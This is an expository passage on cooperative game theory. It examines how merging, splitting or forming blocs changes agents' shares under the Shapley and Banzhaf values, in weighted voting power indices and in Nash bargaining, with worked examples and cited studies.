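A group can end up better off after a round of mergers even though its own merger reduced its share. Suppose a safe needs five keyholders, and two of them merge into one agent while the other three merge into another. Compared with five separate agents, the pair gains, going from 2/5 to 1/2, and the group of three loses, going from 3/5 to 1/2. But if the pair had stayed separate while the other three merged, there would have been three agents with equal shares, and the pair would have had 2/3.

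### Why pairs are neutral under the Banzhaf value

A short calculation shows why merging two agents never changes their joint raw (not rescaled) Banzhaf value. Choose any coalition $S$ of the other agents. Agent $i$ can join $S$ with or without $j$, and $j$ can join with or without $i$. Their four marginal contributions add up to

$$\begin{aligned}&[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)]+[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})]\\&+[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)]+[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})]\\&=2\,[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S)].\end{aligned}$$

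The worths of coalitions with only one of the two agents cancel out, so the right-hand side is twice what the merged agent would add to $S$. Summing this over every $S$ and dividing by $2^{n-1}$ gives the pair's total Banzhaf value. The factor of 2 reduces the denominator to $2^{n-2}$, which is the correct denominator for the merged agent because the merged game has $n-1$ agents. The pair's total therefore equals the merged agent's value.

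Under the Banzhaf value, each member of a coalition of size $s$ gets $1/2^{s-1}$ of the coalition's dividend. When two members merge, the size falls by one and the share per agent doubles, so the merged agent gets the same share as the two members did together. Under the Shapley value, the share per agent rises only from $1/s$ to $1/(s-1)$, so the merged agent gets a smaller share than the two did together if the coalition has any other members.

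The cancellation requires every coalition of the other agents to count equally. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) confirms that, among the symmetric rules that average marginal contributions, only the Banzhaf value is neutral for pairs, and only the Shapley value always adds up to the worth of all the agents.

### Lehrer's condition

Later authors describe the result behind this neutrality differently. Lehrer's condition in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988) is that a merged pair receives at least as much as its two members received separately. Knudsen and Østerdal credit Lehrer with showing that merging is always profitable under the Banzhaf value, which sounds as if pairs should gain, but the inequality only allows for a gain. Nowak, in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, uses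 the stricter condition that the two amounts be equal, known as 2-efficiency, and notes that Lehrer had already proved this equality for the Banzhaf value.

The two conditions coincide for many rules. Suppose a rule is additive, so that the credits for two games add up to the credits for their sum, and suppose merging never hurts a pair. Casajus considers the game $-v$, in which every worth has the opposite sign. Since $v$ and $-v$ add up to a game in which everything is worth 0, each agent's credit in $-v$ is minus its credit in $v$. Merging doesn't hurt the pair in $-v$ either, so it can't help the pair in $v$, and the pair's total credit must be the same whether or not it merges.

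This argument needs games with negative worths. If separate groups never lose by working together, one could pay each agent just what it is worth alone. That rule is additive, and a pair can gain by merging because it may be worth more together than apart. The argument also needs the rule to be additive. Nowak's counterexample pays each agent the smallest contribution it makes to any coalition, and it satisfies Lehrer's inequality but not the equality. Marcie and Pattie get nothing separately, because neither adds anything when alone, but as a merged agent they get 750 grams.

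The equality and one other condition are enough to determine the Banzhaf value. Casajus proves that it is the only rule that satisfies 2-efficiency and pays an agent who always adds the same amount exactly that amount. Unanimity games show how splitting halves the payoffs. A single required agent gets 1. If she splits into two interchangeable agents, 2-efficiency keeps their total at 1, so each gets 1/2. If one of them splits again, its two parts get 1/4 each. All three agents are now interchangeable, so the remaining agent's payoff also falls to 1/4.

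### Larger mergers and rescaled values

That fall in an outsider's credit is why neutrality for pairs doesn't extend to larger groups. Suppose a safe needs four keys. Each keyholder's Banzhaf value is 1/8, so three of them have 3/8 in total. If two of the three merge, they still have 1/4 between them, but only three agents now have to meet, so the third keyholder's value rises from 1/8 to 1/4. If she then joins them, the merged agent gets 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Each merger was neutral for the two agents involved, but the three keyholders' total rose from 3/8 to 1/2.

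In general, if $t$ agents merge, the group's part of a dividend is multiplied by

$$\frac{2^{t-1}}{t},$$

where $t$ again counts only the merging agents who belong to the coalition in question. The factor is 1 for one or two agents, 4/3 for three and 2 for four. A larger merger thus increases the group's part of positive and negative dividends alike, whereas a merger under the Shapley value reduces both. If all three children merge, for example, their total raw Banzhaf value falls from 1,187.5 grams to 1,000, because they take on more of the −750.

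The effect also works in reverse for an agent who splits. Burnat and Davidson calculate that if one of two required agents splits into $k$ required agents, their total raw Banzhaf value is $k/2^k$. Splitting into two leaves the total at 1/2, but splitting into three reduces it to 3/8. Splitting into three or more agents therefore lowers the total under the raw Banzhaf value, although it raises the total under the Shapley value.

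Rescaling the Banzhaf value to divide money ends its neutrality even for pairs, because a merger can change the outsiders' values. When two of the three keyholders merge, their combined raw value stays at 1/2, but the third keyholder's value rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so the pair's share of the credit falls from 2/3 to 1/2. According to *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009), if $k$ of $n$ required agents merge, together they get $1/(n-k+1)$ under both the Shapley value and the rescaled Banzhaf value, so rescaling makes their loss as large as it is under the Shapley value.

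In other games, rescaling makes a merger profitable, as it did for Marcie and Pattie when Charlie's raw value fell. The same happens in Knudsen and Østerdal's game with worths of 1, 3, 6 and 9. The pair's raw value is 4.75 before and after the merger, but each outsider's falls from 2.375 to 2.25. When the values are scaled to add up to 9, the merger raises the pair's value from 4.5 to about 4.62.

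After rescaling, whether a pair gains by merging thus depends on the same dividends as under the Shapley value, those of coalitions containing both members and at least one outsider, though with different weights. With only three agents there is just one such dividend, so if all the raw values are positive, two agents gain by merging under the rescaled Banzhaf value exactly when they gain under the Shapley value. A designer who picks the Banzhaf value because it is neutral keeps that protection only when the raw values are used, as in ranking agents by influence, and even then only against pairs.

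### Sending a proxy or sharing access

Two agents can also cooperate without becoming one entry on the list. Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, compares two such agreements. Under a *proxy agreement*, one agent always acts for both, and the other contributes nothing without her. This has the same effect on their total Shapley or Banzhaf value as a merger. Under an *association agreement*, either agent can use everything that both of them have. Two keyholders would make a proxy agreement by giving both keys to one of them, and an association agreement by copying each other's keys. With three keyholders, the pair's total credit is as follows:

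| What the two keyholders do | Shapley value | Raw Banzhaf value | Rescaled Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps one key | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One holds both keys | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each holds copies of both keys | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

Copying the keys is the worst choice under the Shapley value because it makes each of the two replaceable while the third keyholder remains indispensable. But sharing access can be better than acting separately. If Marcie and Pattie can each spend all 9 of their dollars, they get about 833 grams between them, compared with 750 when they act separately and 875 when they merge. Sharing gives them less than merging because Charlie can add something only if somebody with the money arrives before him, and that happens more often when two people have access to it.

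Haller's results for voting are similarly mixed. Under the Shapley value, a proxy agreement weakens the pair in some games where votes have different weights, but never in majority games with one vote per person, apart from trivial cases. Those cases must include unanimity, since the keyholders lose by such an agreement. An association agreement weakens a pair in one-person-one-vote games if the quorum is high enough. Neither agreement changes the pair's total raw Banzhaf value in any game. In another paper, Casajus proves that the neutrality conditions for these agreements are equivalent. With more than two agents, any one of these conditions singles out the Banzhaf value if we also require that an agent who always adds the same amount receives exactly that amount.

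## When do voters gain by forming a bloc or dividing their votes?

In most votes a coalition either wins or loses, so its worth is 1 or 0. In a *weighted voting game*, each voter has a number of votes, called a weight, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed *quota*. The voters might be parties in a parliament, shareholders in a company or countries on a council.

A voter is *pivotal* if they turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. The *Shapley–Shubik index* is the Shapley value of a voting game. It equals the share of all orders of arrival in which the voter is pivotal. The Banzhaf value is the share of the other voters' coalitions for which the voter is pivotal. Voting researchers call it the "probabilistic Banzhaf index" and often use "Banzhaf index" for a version rescaled to add up to 1 across all voters.

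### Two of five voters merge

Five voters have one vote each. They are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/5, and any two have 2/5 between them. If two merge into a bloc with two votes, only four voters remain to be ordered, and the bloc is equally likely to arrive in each of the four positions.

| The bloc's position | Votes before it arrives | Votes after it arrives | Pivotal if the quota is three? | Pivotal if the quota is five? |
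|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | No | No |
| Second | 1 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Third | 2 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Fourth | 3 | 5 | No | Yes |

When two of five equal voters merge, their combined power rises from 2/5 to 1/2 under a majority quota of three, but falls to 1/4 under unanimity. The bloc casts two votes at once, so under majority rule it is pivotal if either is the deciding third vote. Under unanimity the last vote decides, and the bloc has a one in four chance of arriving last. Quotas of two and four also give the bloc 1/2, so the pair loses by merging only if the quota is one or five.

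Under majority rule, the first merger cuts each outsider's power from 1/5 to 1/6, but the outsiders can respond by merging too. If two of them merge, that leaves two pairs and a single voter. Any two of these three can win, so each has 1/3 of the power. The second pair gains nothing, since its members already had 1/3 between them. But the first pair falls to 1/3, less than the 2/5 it had before anyone merged, and the single voter's power doubles to 1/3. If all three outsiders merge instead, they have three of the five votes and all the power.

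### A share of a prize or a say in the outcome

Whether the first pair has really gained depends on what voters want from power. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, distinguish a share of a prize that the winners divide, such as ministerial posts, from influence over decisions that affect everyone. They measure the first with the Shapley–Shubik index and the second with the unscaled Banzhaf value. Partners can divide a prize however they like, so they gain from forming a bloc if their combined share goes up. They can't divide influence this way, because each member's influence depends on the internal rule that decides how the bloc votes.

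Felsenthal and Machover prove that a member's influence through a bloc is their Banzhaf value in the internal vote multiplied by the bloc's Banzhaf value in the main vote. With five voters under majority rule, each has a Banzhaf value of 3/8, because the other four split two against two in six of their sixteen possible combinations. A bloc of two has a value of 3/4. If the bloc votes yes only when both members do, each member has 1/2 inside the bloc and therefore 3/8 overall, the same as before. In any game, no bloc of two gives both members more influence.

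Voters do better in a bloc of three if they decide by majority among themselves. Each then has a Banzhaf value of 1/2 inside the bloc, and because the bloc wins every vote, each also has 1/2 overall, up from 3/8. The bloc's own value is 1, less than the 9/8 its members had in total, so comparing totals, as one should for a prize, would wrongly suggest that they shouldn't form it.

A bloc can also have more power than its members' total without benefiting them all. Under the voting weights of the fifteen-member European Council of Ministers, a bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have had a Banzhaf value of 0.1975, compared with a total of 0.1951 for the three countries separately. Yet Felsenthal and Machover find that every internal rule would have left at least one of them less influential than before. For example, if Germany needed the support of just one partner, its influence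 would rise, but that of the Netherlands would fall from 0.059 to 0.049. By contrast, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece could all have gained from a bloc that gave them one vote each and required three votes to act.

### Dividing votes between names

Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) point out in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* that a party that splits in two and keeps voting the same way has no more influence over decisions than before. It may still collect more of a prize if each party's share depends on its power index. In *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, Haris Aziz, Mike Paterson and their coauthors work out how much more. In their simplest examples, three voters have two votes each, and one of them splits into two names with one vote each.

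| Votes needed, out of six | Power before the split | Shapley–Shubik index after | Rescaled Banzhaf index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Five | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Six | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Splitting helps the voter when the quota is six, because a coalition needs both names to win. It hurts when the quota is five, because the other two voters have four votes between them and need only one of the names.

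Those two quotas are also the extreme cases for the Shapley–Shubik index. In a game with $n$ voters, a voter with index $\varphi$ who splits into two names ends up with a total between

$$\frac{2}{n+1}\,\varphi \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2n}{n+1}\,\varphi.$$

The lower limit has a short proof. If the two names stand side by side in the voter's place in any order where the voter was pivotal, one of them must be pivotal, whichever comes first. Each such order therefore yields at least two new orders in which one of the names is pivotal. The total number of orders grows by a factor of $n+1$, so the names together have at least $2/(n+1)$ of the voter's original power. With three voters, the lower and upper limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times the original power, as in the table.

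Under the rescaled Banzhaf index, splitting into two names can also at most double a voter's power, but it can nearly double it in a case where the voter's Shapley–Shubik index falls. Suppose one of 100 voters has two votes, the others have one each, and 99 of the 101 votes are needed. The voter with two votes has about 1.04 percent of the rescaled Banzhaf power, only slightly more than each of the others. Splitting makes all 101 names equal, so the voter's two names together hold 2/101, or about 1.98 percent. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the same split lowers the voter's power from 2 percent to about 1.98 percent.

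Splitting can also reduce a voter's power more under the rescaled Banzhaf index than under the Shapley–Shubik index. Suppose one voter has 200 votes, another 99 voters have one vote each, and the quota is 150. The large voter decides every result. If that voter splits into two names with 100 votes each, their combined power falls from 100 percent to about 50 percent under the Shapley–Shubik index and about 20 percent under the rescaled Banzhaf index. Both indices count cases in which the two names vote differently and the small voters can decide the result. The Banzhaf index gives those cases more weight. The two names might never disagree, but a rule that assigns credit by either index doesn't account for who controls them.

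A safer way for a large voter to split is into names with one vote each. If every other voter also has one vote, all names are equal, and the large voter's share of the power is exactly their share of the votes. Gafni and colleagues prove that under the Shapley–Shubik index this is always at least half of what the best possible split would bring. The gain over staying whole can be large. For example, someone with 90 votes who faces ten voters with one vote each under a unanimity rule has 1/11 of the power under one name and 9/10 under ninety.

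### Taking over someone else's votes

A voter can also *annex* another, as when one shareholder buys another's shares. The annexer keeps all the combined voter's power, so it gains whenever that power exceeds what it had alone, even if the pair's total falls. Under unanimity, where merging lowers a pair's total, annexing one voter raises the annexer's power from 1/$n$ to 1/($n-1$).

Annexation never lowers the annexer's Shapley–Shubik index, but it can lower the annexer's rescaled Banzhaf index. In Aziz and colleagues' example, the quota is 11, two large voters have six and five votes, and five small voters have one each. If the voter with six annexes a small voter, its share of the power falls from 47.8 to 47.2 percent. Its unscaled Banzhaf value rises slightly, from 33/64 to 34/64, but each remaining small voter's value doubles from 1/64 to 2/64, so the total for all voters rises proportionally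 more. Annexing a smaller voter can also give the annexer more rescaled Banzhaf power than annexing a larger one. With a quota of nine and weights of 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a voter with three votes does better by annexing the voter with two than by annexing the other voter with three.

### Does computational difficulty help?

Working out whether a manipulation benefits voters can take an enormous amount of computation when there are many voters and large weights. Aziz and colleagues prove that it is *NP-hard* to tell whether a voter can gain by splitting, or whether voters would gain from a given merger, under the Shapley–Shubik or rescaled Banzhaf index. This means that a fast method for every such case would also give fast solutions to many well-known problems for which none is known.

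One of those problems is to decide whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal totals. The proof for splitting under the Banzhaf index turns the list into a voting game. The other voters' weights are multiples of the numbers, the voter who might split has two votes, and the quota is two votes above half of the others' total. If the numbers can't be divided this way, the voter is never pivotal, whether or not it splits. If they can, the voter gains by splitting. Anyone who could always tell whether to split could therefore solve the original problem.

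Under the probabilistic Banzhaf index, a merger of two voters never changes their total power, so it is trivial to assess. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, show that deciding whether a merger of three or more voters is beneficial is complete for the class PP, which researchers believe to be much harder than NP. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the problem is already PP-complete for two merging voters. Problems in PP can require comparing two huge counts, and assessing a merger involves such a comparison. In Rey and Rothe's construction, a merger of three gains with some combinations of the other voters and loses with others, so it increases the three voters' total power only if the gains outnumber the losses.

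These results describe the worst case. If the weights are moderate whole numbers, like seats in a parliament, a computer can check every way to split a voter's votes between two names in a reasonable time. If the other voters' weights are large, it can estimate the indices by sampling random orders. Some cases need no calculation. For example, a voter always gains by splitting under unanimity. Aziz and colleagues also tested every two-way split of one voter's votes in random games with 5 to 24 voters and about 200 votes each. They found a beneficial split in more than 95.5 percent of cases under the Shapley–Shubik index and 92.5 percent under the rescaled Banzhaf index.

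Fewer than 40 percent of the splits tested under the Shapley–Shubik index were profitable, so a party that splits at random will probably lose, but one that runs a search first will usually find a way to gain. Computational difficulty therefore protects a designer mainly against manipulators who can't run such a search by computer, or in games so complicated that the designer can't easily calculate the payments either.

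### Will the bloc hold together?

Three of five equal voters can form a bloc and take the whole prize. But two of them could then outvote the third and keep that member's share. The power indices treat a bloc as a single voter, so they can't show whether its members will stay together.

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models coalitions that can expel their own members. Each person has a fixed amount of power, which could be votes or guns. A coalition with more than half of all the power can expel everyone else and rule. Members who hold a majority of the power within that coalition can then expel the rest, and nobody who is expelled can return. The final coalition divides the prize in proportion to its members' power and can't commit to any other division, so each person wants to belong to the coalition with the least total power that will include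 them and survive.

A pair survives only if the two people have exactly equal power. If their powers are 3 and 4, the stronger one has a majority of the pair's power and expels the other. This is why the result holds *generically*, meaning for all power levels except the rare ones at which two different groups have exactly the same total.

Three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can last as a coalition. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part. Likewise, a larger coalition lasts if no majority within it would itself last. Among the lasting coalitions with enough power to rule, the one with the least total power takes over.

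Being powerful can therefore be a disadvantage. If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins the three, the original three hold 12 of the total 22 and expel the newcomer. None of them would rather side with the newcomer, who outweighs any two of them and would soon rule alone. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, however, the three strongest expel the weakest. If the strongest were expelled instead, the person with 7 would outweigh the other two combined and could expel them as well.

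Requiring a larger majority doesn't always protect members either. If expulsion takes more than two thirds of the power, the group of three becomes unstable, because the people with 4 and 5 can expel the one with 3 and neither can then expel the other.

Exact ties have a similar effect. Two equal voters can't expel each other, so a pair lasts. A group of three doesn't last, because two of its members can safely expel the third. A group of four lasts because any three who expelled the fourth wouldn't last themselves. The model therefore predicts that four of the five equal voters will expel the fifth. If their weights differ even slightly, the three lightest voters rule instead.

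The assumption that expelled members can't return fits a junta better than a parliament, where a party that leaves the government keeps its seats and may join the next one. The assumption of proportional division has more support. Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies finding that parties' shares of cabinet posts closely follow their shares of the governing coalition's seats or voting weight. If posts are divided this way, a party inside the government gains nothing directly by splitting, and forming a bloc matters mainly because it changes which parties enter the government.

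If two people merge so firmly that neither can ever expel the other, their combined share of the prize can rise or fall. In the group with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the two weakest people get 7/12 between them when they stay separate. If they merge, the person with 5 would no longer join them against the strongest, because the bloc, with a power of 7, could expel that person next. The bloc and the other two people then all rule together, and the bloc's share falls to 7/22. In the group with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the same kind of merger helps the two weakest people. When they stay separate, the one with 4 gets 4/21 and the one with 2 gets nothing. As a bloc with a power of 6, they both get into the ruling coalition and receive 6/23 between them.

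## How does the list of parties change a bargain?

Unlike a majority vote, a bargain requires every party to agree, so even the smallest party can block a deal. Two parties that merge have one veto instead of two, and under the standard rule for dividing the gains from a deal, this can cost them money.

### The Nash solution and Harsanyi's paradox

John Nash proposed that rule in 1950. It uses the set of deals the parties could agree on and the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Write $x_i$ for party $i$'s utility from a deal and $d_i$ for its utility without one. The *Nash solution* is the deal that maximizes the product of everyone's gains,

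$$(x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)\cdots(x_n-d_n).$$

The product of the parties' gains is zero if any party gains nothing, so the rule favors balanced deals. The units in which a party measures its utility don't matter, because doubling one party's numbers doubles the product for every deal, so the same deal still has the highest one.

Suppose $n$ people can divide a dollar if they all agree, get nothing otherwise and care only about their own money. Whenever two shares differ, evening them out raises the product, so the product is largest when everyone gets $1/n$. Now two of the people merge and agree to halve whatever they get. There are only $n-1$ parties left, so the pair gets $1/(n-1)$ and each member gets $1/(2(n-1))$. Each member's loss is

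$$\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{2(n-1)}=\frac{n-2}{2n(n-1)},$$

which is positive whenever $n$ is more than 2. With three people, each member of the pair drops from 33 cents to 25, and the third person rises from 33 cents to 50.

Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can do worse bargaining as a group than alone, as Vidal-Puga (2005) recounts in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*. Economists call this the *joint-bargaining paradox*. The arithmetic is the same as for the keyholders under the Shapley value, because everyone who divides the dollar is indispensable. In *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) give each member of a group of $c$ people $1/(pc)$ when everyone belongs to a group, where $p$ is the number of groups. They also prove that five rules for more general games give the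 same solution in bargaining problems, so the paradox doesn't depend on which of the five is used.

The loss from merging seems paradoxical because people expect to gain by bargaining as a group. Imai argues in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* that this expectation usually comes from situations in which a deal doesn't need everyone's consent. An employer can often replace one worker who walks out, but not the whole workforce, so the workers gain by forming a union. In Nash's model, any one of ten workers could shut the factory down, and together they would get 10/11 of the proceeds if they bargained as individuals but only 1/2 as a union.

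The paradox also matters less when members can't leave their group. In *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues give the example of countries negotiating over greenhouse gases, each on behalf of its local governments. A local government might do better bargaining for itself, but it can't leave the country to do so.

### Keeping the right to talk

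One way to remove the paradox is to give each party a weight $w_i$ and raise its gain to the power $w_i$ before multiplying. When the parties divide a dollar, their shares are then proportional to their weights. A merged pair with a weight of 2 gets $2/n$, the same total its members got separately.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, describe a family of rules that give a group of $c$ people bargaining power proportional to $c^{\alpha}$, for a constant $\alpha \ge 0$. Dividing a dollar by such a rule works like dividing the fixed pot among six people by points for size, so only $\alpha=1$ is neutral. A smaller $\alpha$ penalizes merging, and a larger one rewards it.

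An analyst can choose any exponent, but real negotiators can't just declare that they have twice the weight. *Group bargaining*, by Sethi and Yoo, models two groups that bargain over a fixed surplus, where each group must ratify the deal by a supermajority of its members. As with $\alpha=0$, a group's total doesn't depend on its size, but it does rise with the majority the group requires. Such a group therefore gains more by requiring a larger majority than by recruiting members.

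Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by arguing that people who merge reduce several "rights to talk" to one. Vidal-Puga starts from this explanation and looks for a procedure that would give larger groups more weight. He treats the right to talk as the chance to make a proposal. Each group first agrees on a proposal among its members. A lottery then picks one group's proposal, and the other groups accept or reject it. After a rejection, the talks either start again or continue without the group whose proposal failed. In an earlier version of the procedure, every group had the same chance in the lottery. In the new version, a group's chance is proportional to its size, so people keep their right to talk when they merge.

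He tests this on an example from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis. Two people are worth 1 each and 2 together, a third is worth about 2.69 alone, and all three are worth about 5.19. The pair and the third person can produce 0.5 more together than apart. If all three bargain separately, the Shapley value gives each of the first two about 1.135. If the first two merge and have one right to talk, they get half of the 0.5, which leaves each with 1.125, slightly less than if they bargained separately. If they merge but keep both rights to talk, they get two thirds of the 0.5, which leaves each with about 1.167.

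Counting each party's members creates a new problem, though, because a party can add people who contribute nothing. Suppose two people can earn a dollar only by working together, so each gets 50 cents. One of them then teams up with a friend who contributes nothing. Under Vidal-Puga's formula, the two friends get about 67 cents, with about 58 going to the one who works and 8 to the other. Vidal-Puga defends this result by arguing that someone who produces nothing may still have bargaining power. But if so, everyone has a reason to add such people to their party.

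Imai traces the paradox to the assumption that a group must act through a single person. In earlier work by Imai and Watanabe, people dividing a dollar could sign binding contracts to share what they received, but each still made and answered offers individually. They all signed such a contract, yet nobody's share changed.

These contracts can even help people who are averse to risk. In another of Imai's examples, one person values money in proportion to the amount, and two others value it by its square root. The two are more afraid of losing the deal, so the Nash solution gives them only 25 cents each and the first person 50. If one of them represents both, their combined share falls from 50 cents to 33. But if both keep bargaining, under a contract that pays one of them a fixed multiple of the square of their joint takings, that person's utility rises in direct proportion to the takings.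 That person then bargains as boldly as the first, and the pair gets 67 cents.

Whether both partners gain depends on the multiple. If it is 0.6, with takings measured in dollars, they end up with 27 and 40 cents. Imai suggests 0.25, but then the bolder partner gets only 11 cents, less than without the contract.

### When a pair could leave together

The paradox arises in pure bargaining, where nobody can achieve anything until everybody agrees. *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (Chae and Heidhues, 2001) shows that in other kinds of bargaining, a group can gain by merging.

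Suppose three people can divide a dollar, but two of them could get an amount $w$ without the third. If the two merge, $w$ becomes their disagreement payoff. They share the remaining $1-w$ equally with the third person, so they get

$$w+\frac{1-w}{2}=\frac{1+w}{2}.$$

What the two people get as separate parties depends on how the rule treats a threat to leave together. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) proposes a version that still maximizes the product of gains over what each person could get alone, with the options of larger groups acting only as constraints. The two people then get 2/3 or $w$, whichever is larger, and they gain by merging whenever $w$ is more than 1/3. If $w$ is 80 cents, for example, they get 80 cents as separate parties, because they can only insist on what they could get elsewhere. As one party they get 90 cents, which is the same 80 cents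 plus half of the remaining 20.

Under the Shapley value, by contrast, the two people do better as separate agents. They would get about 93 cents separately and 90 cents as one agent, because even when separate they get full credit for what they can do without the third person, plus two of the three equal shares of the remainder.

### Two cable operators

Agents can also gain by merging when they bargain in separate markets. Until the Cable Act of 1992, American cable operators could retransmit broadcasters' programs for free. The Act let broadcasters demand payment, and people in the industry widely believed that operators with systems in many places could negotiate better terms. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues ask why this would be true if the markets are independent. In their model, each of two towns has one cable operator and one broadcaster,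 who bargain over the profit from carrying the channel. The two operators then merge and bargain with both broadcasters simultaneously.

The answer depends on how much each side fears a breakdown. Let $v$ be a party's utility of money, $d$ the money it will have without a deal and $x$ what the deal adds. The amount it would give up to avoid a small chance of breakdown, per unit of that chance, is

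$$\mu=\frac{v(x+d)-v(d)}{v'(x+d)}.$$

In ordinary two-party bargaining, the Nash solution is the division at which both parties have the same $\mu$. Chae and Heidhues extend this to groups by adding up the members' amounts.

Suppose everyone values money by its square root and the profit in each town is 1. Before the merger, $d$ is 0 and $\mu$ is $2x$ for a side that gets $x$, so the two sides split the profit equally. After the merger, the operators assume the deal in the other town will go through. If their company gets $x$ in each town and they share its income equally, each operator has $x$ if both deals succeed and $x/2$ if one fails. Each is now willing to give up only about $0.59x$, and the two together about $1.17x$. The broadcaster's figure is $2(1-x)$. The two figures are equal when $x$ is about 0.63, so the merger raises the operators' share in each town from 50 to 63 percent.

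The income from one town makes the operators bolder in the other, which Chae and Heidhues call the *fall-back position effect*. Each partner also bears only half of any loss, which they call the *risk-sharing effect*. With square-root utility, the whole gain comes from the fall-back position effect. If people's aversion to a given gamble doesn't change as they get richer, the gain comes entirely from sharing the risk.

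If the operators don't mind risk, both effects disappear and the merger changes nothing. So the model explains less about large companies, whose shareholders can spread their risks in other ways. Chae and Heidhues cite evidence that suppliers earn less when their buyers are more concentrated, but this could have other causes, such as weaker competition among buyers.

The partners must also divide the gain. If they are alike and the two towns are alike, they both benefit even without a contract. If one town is much more profitable, its operator might lose by merging, because once the money is pooled, what each operator could have earned alone no longer affects the split. A binding contract solves this by fixing the shares in advance.

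### One utility function for everyone

Parties can go further than sharing money and adopt a common utility function for all their joint decisions. Harsanyi proved a theorem about what such a function must look like. Suppose the members and the group all rank gambles by expected utility, and the group never ranks one option below another that every member likes less or equally well. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

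$$U=b+a_1U_1+a_2U_2+\dots+a_nU_n,$$

where $b$ is a constant and no weight is negative. The theorem doesn't fix the weights.

The Nash solution chooses the weights indirectly. It maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which is the same as maximizing the sum of the gains' logarithms, and the slope of $\log(x_i-d_i)$ is $1/(x_i-d_i)$. If the parties can randomize between deals, the Nash solution therefore maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with each party's weight equal to 1 divided by its gain. Another approach is to rescale everyone's utilities, for instance so that they have the same variance, and then add them up. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues against this because it can leave some parties worse off than if they had never cooperated.

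The simplest approach gives every party one unit of weight, and this rewards splitting. Suppose two parties share a budget, and each wants to spend it on its own cause. The group maximizes $U_1+U_2$. If the second party splits into two parties with the same goal, the group maximizes $U_1+2U_2$, even though nobody's goals have changed. How much money this moves depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish:

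| Utility from spending $y$ on a cause | The second cause's share before the split | Its share after the split |
|---|---|---|
| $\log y$ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $\sqrt{y}$ | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| $y$ | Any division is equally good | The whole budget |

With constant returns, one extra name is enough to take everything. Merging has the opposite effect. If two parties with different goals merge and receive one unit of weight between them, each goal counts half as much as before. If they bring both their units with them, the merger changes nothing. (Whether such a pair really has a single utility function is a separate question.)

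### A player who can only watch

A new party can disrupt a bargain even if it has no power to affect the outcome. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which one player cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so their utilities are

$$U_1=2q-p,\qquad U_2=2p-q.$$

Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If neither is willing to cooperate more than the other, only the outcomes where $p=q$ remain. Full cooperation is the best of these for both players, so it is the only one that is *Pareto optimal* among them, meaning that none of the others would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

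Now add a spectator who has no options but dislikes the players' success, with a utility of

$$U_3=-U_1-U_2=-(p+q).$$

The three utilities always add up to zero, so any change that helps one party must hurt another. Every outcome is now Pareto optimal, including the one where nobody cooperates. Requiring a Pareto optimal outcome with $p=q$ therefore no longer distinguishes full cooperation from none.

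The other methods do no better. If the disagreement point is mutual defection, no deal can benefit all three parties, so the Nash solution cannot select one. A shared utility function that gives each party one unit of weight is zero everywhere. Adding a second spectator with the same preferences as the first changes the function to $-(p+q)$, which favors mutual defection.

One response is to look for a *stratified* Pareto optimum. Each player specifies whose actions affect its utility or its view of what is fair. A change counts as an improvement for a player if that player gains, nobody it depends on (directly or through others) loses, and the change alters only the actions of players it depends on. An outcome is a stratified optimum if no player has such an improvement. The two players in the dilemma depend on each other but not on the spectator, so moving from mutual defection to mutual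 cooperation counts as an improvement for them, whatever the spectator prefers. To find a stratified optimum, one settles the bargain among players who depend on nobody outside their group, then holds their actions fixed and moves on to the rest.

This works for a spectator with no power but fails if the spectator has even a little. Suppose the spectator must choose one of the two players to receive a bonus of one ten-billionth of a unit. Both players now depend on the spectator, and if the utilities still add up to zero, every outcome is optimal again. A negligible power should have a negligible effect, but that would require a notion of dependence that comes in degrees. With infinitely many players, there may also be no stratified optimum.

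Not every powerless party is spiteful. A neighbor who breathes the smoke from two factories also has preferences but no options, and the factory owners could reach a stratified optimum without giving the neighbor any weight. The method addresses what the players could agree on, which may differ from what they ought to do.

### Cooperating without contact

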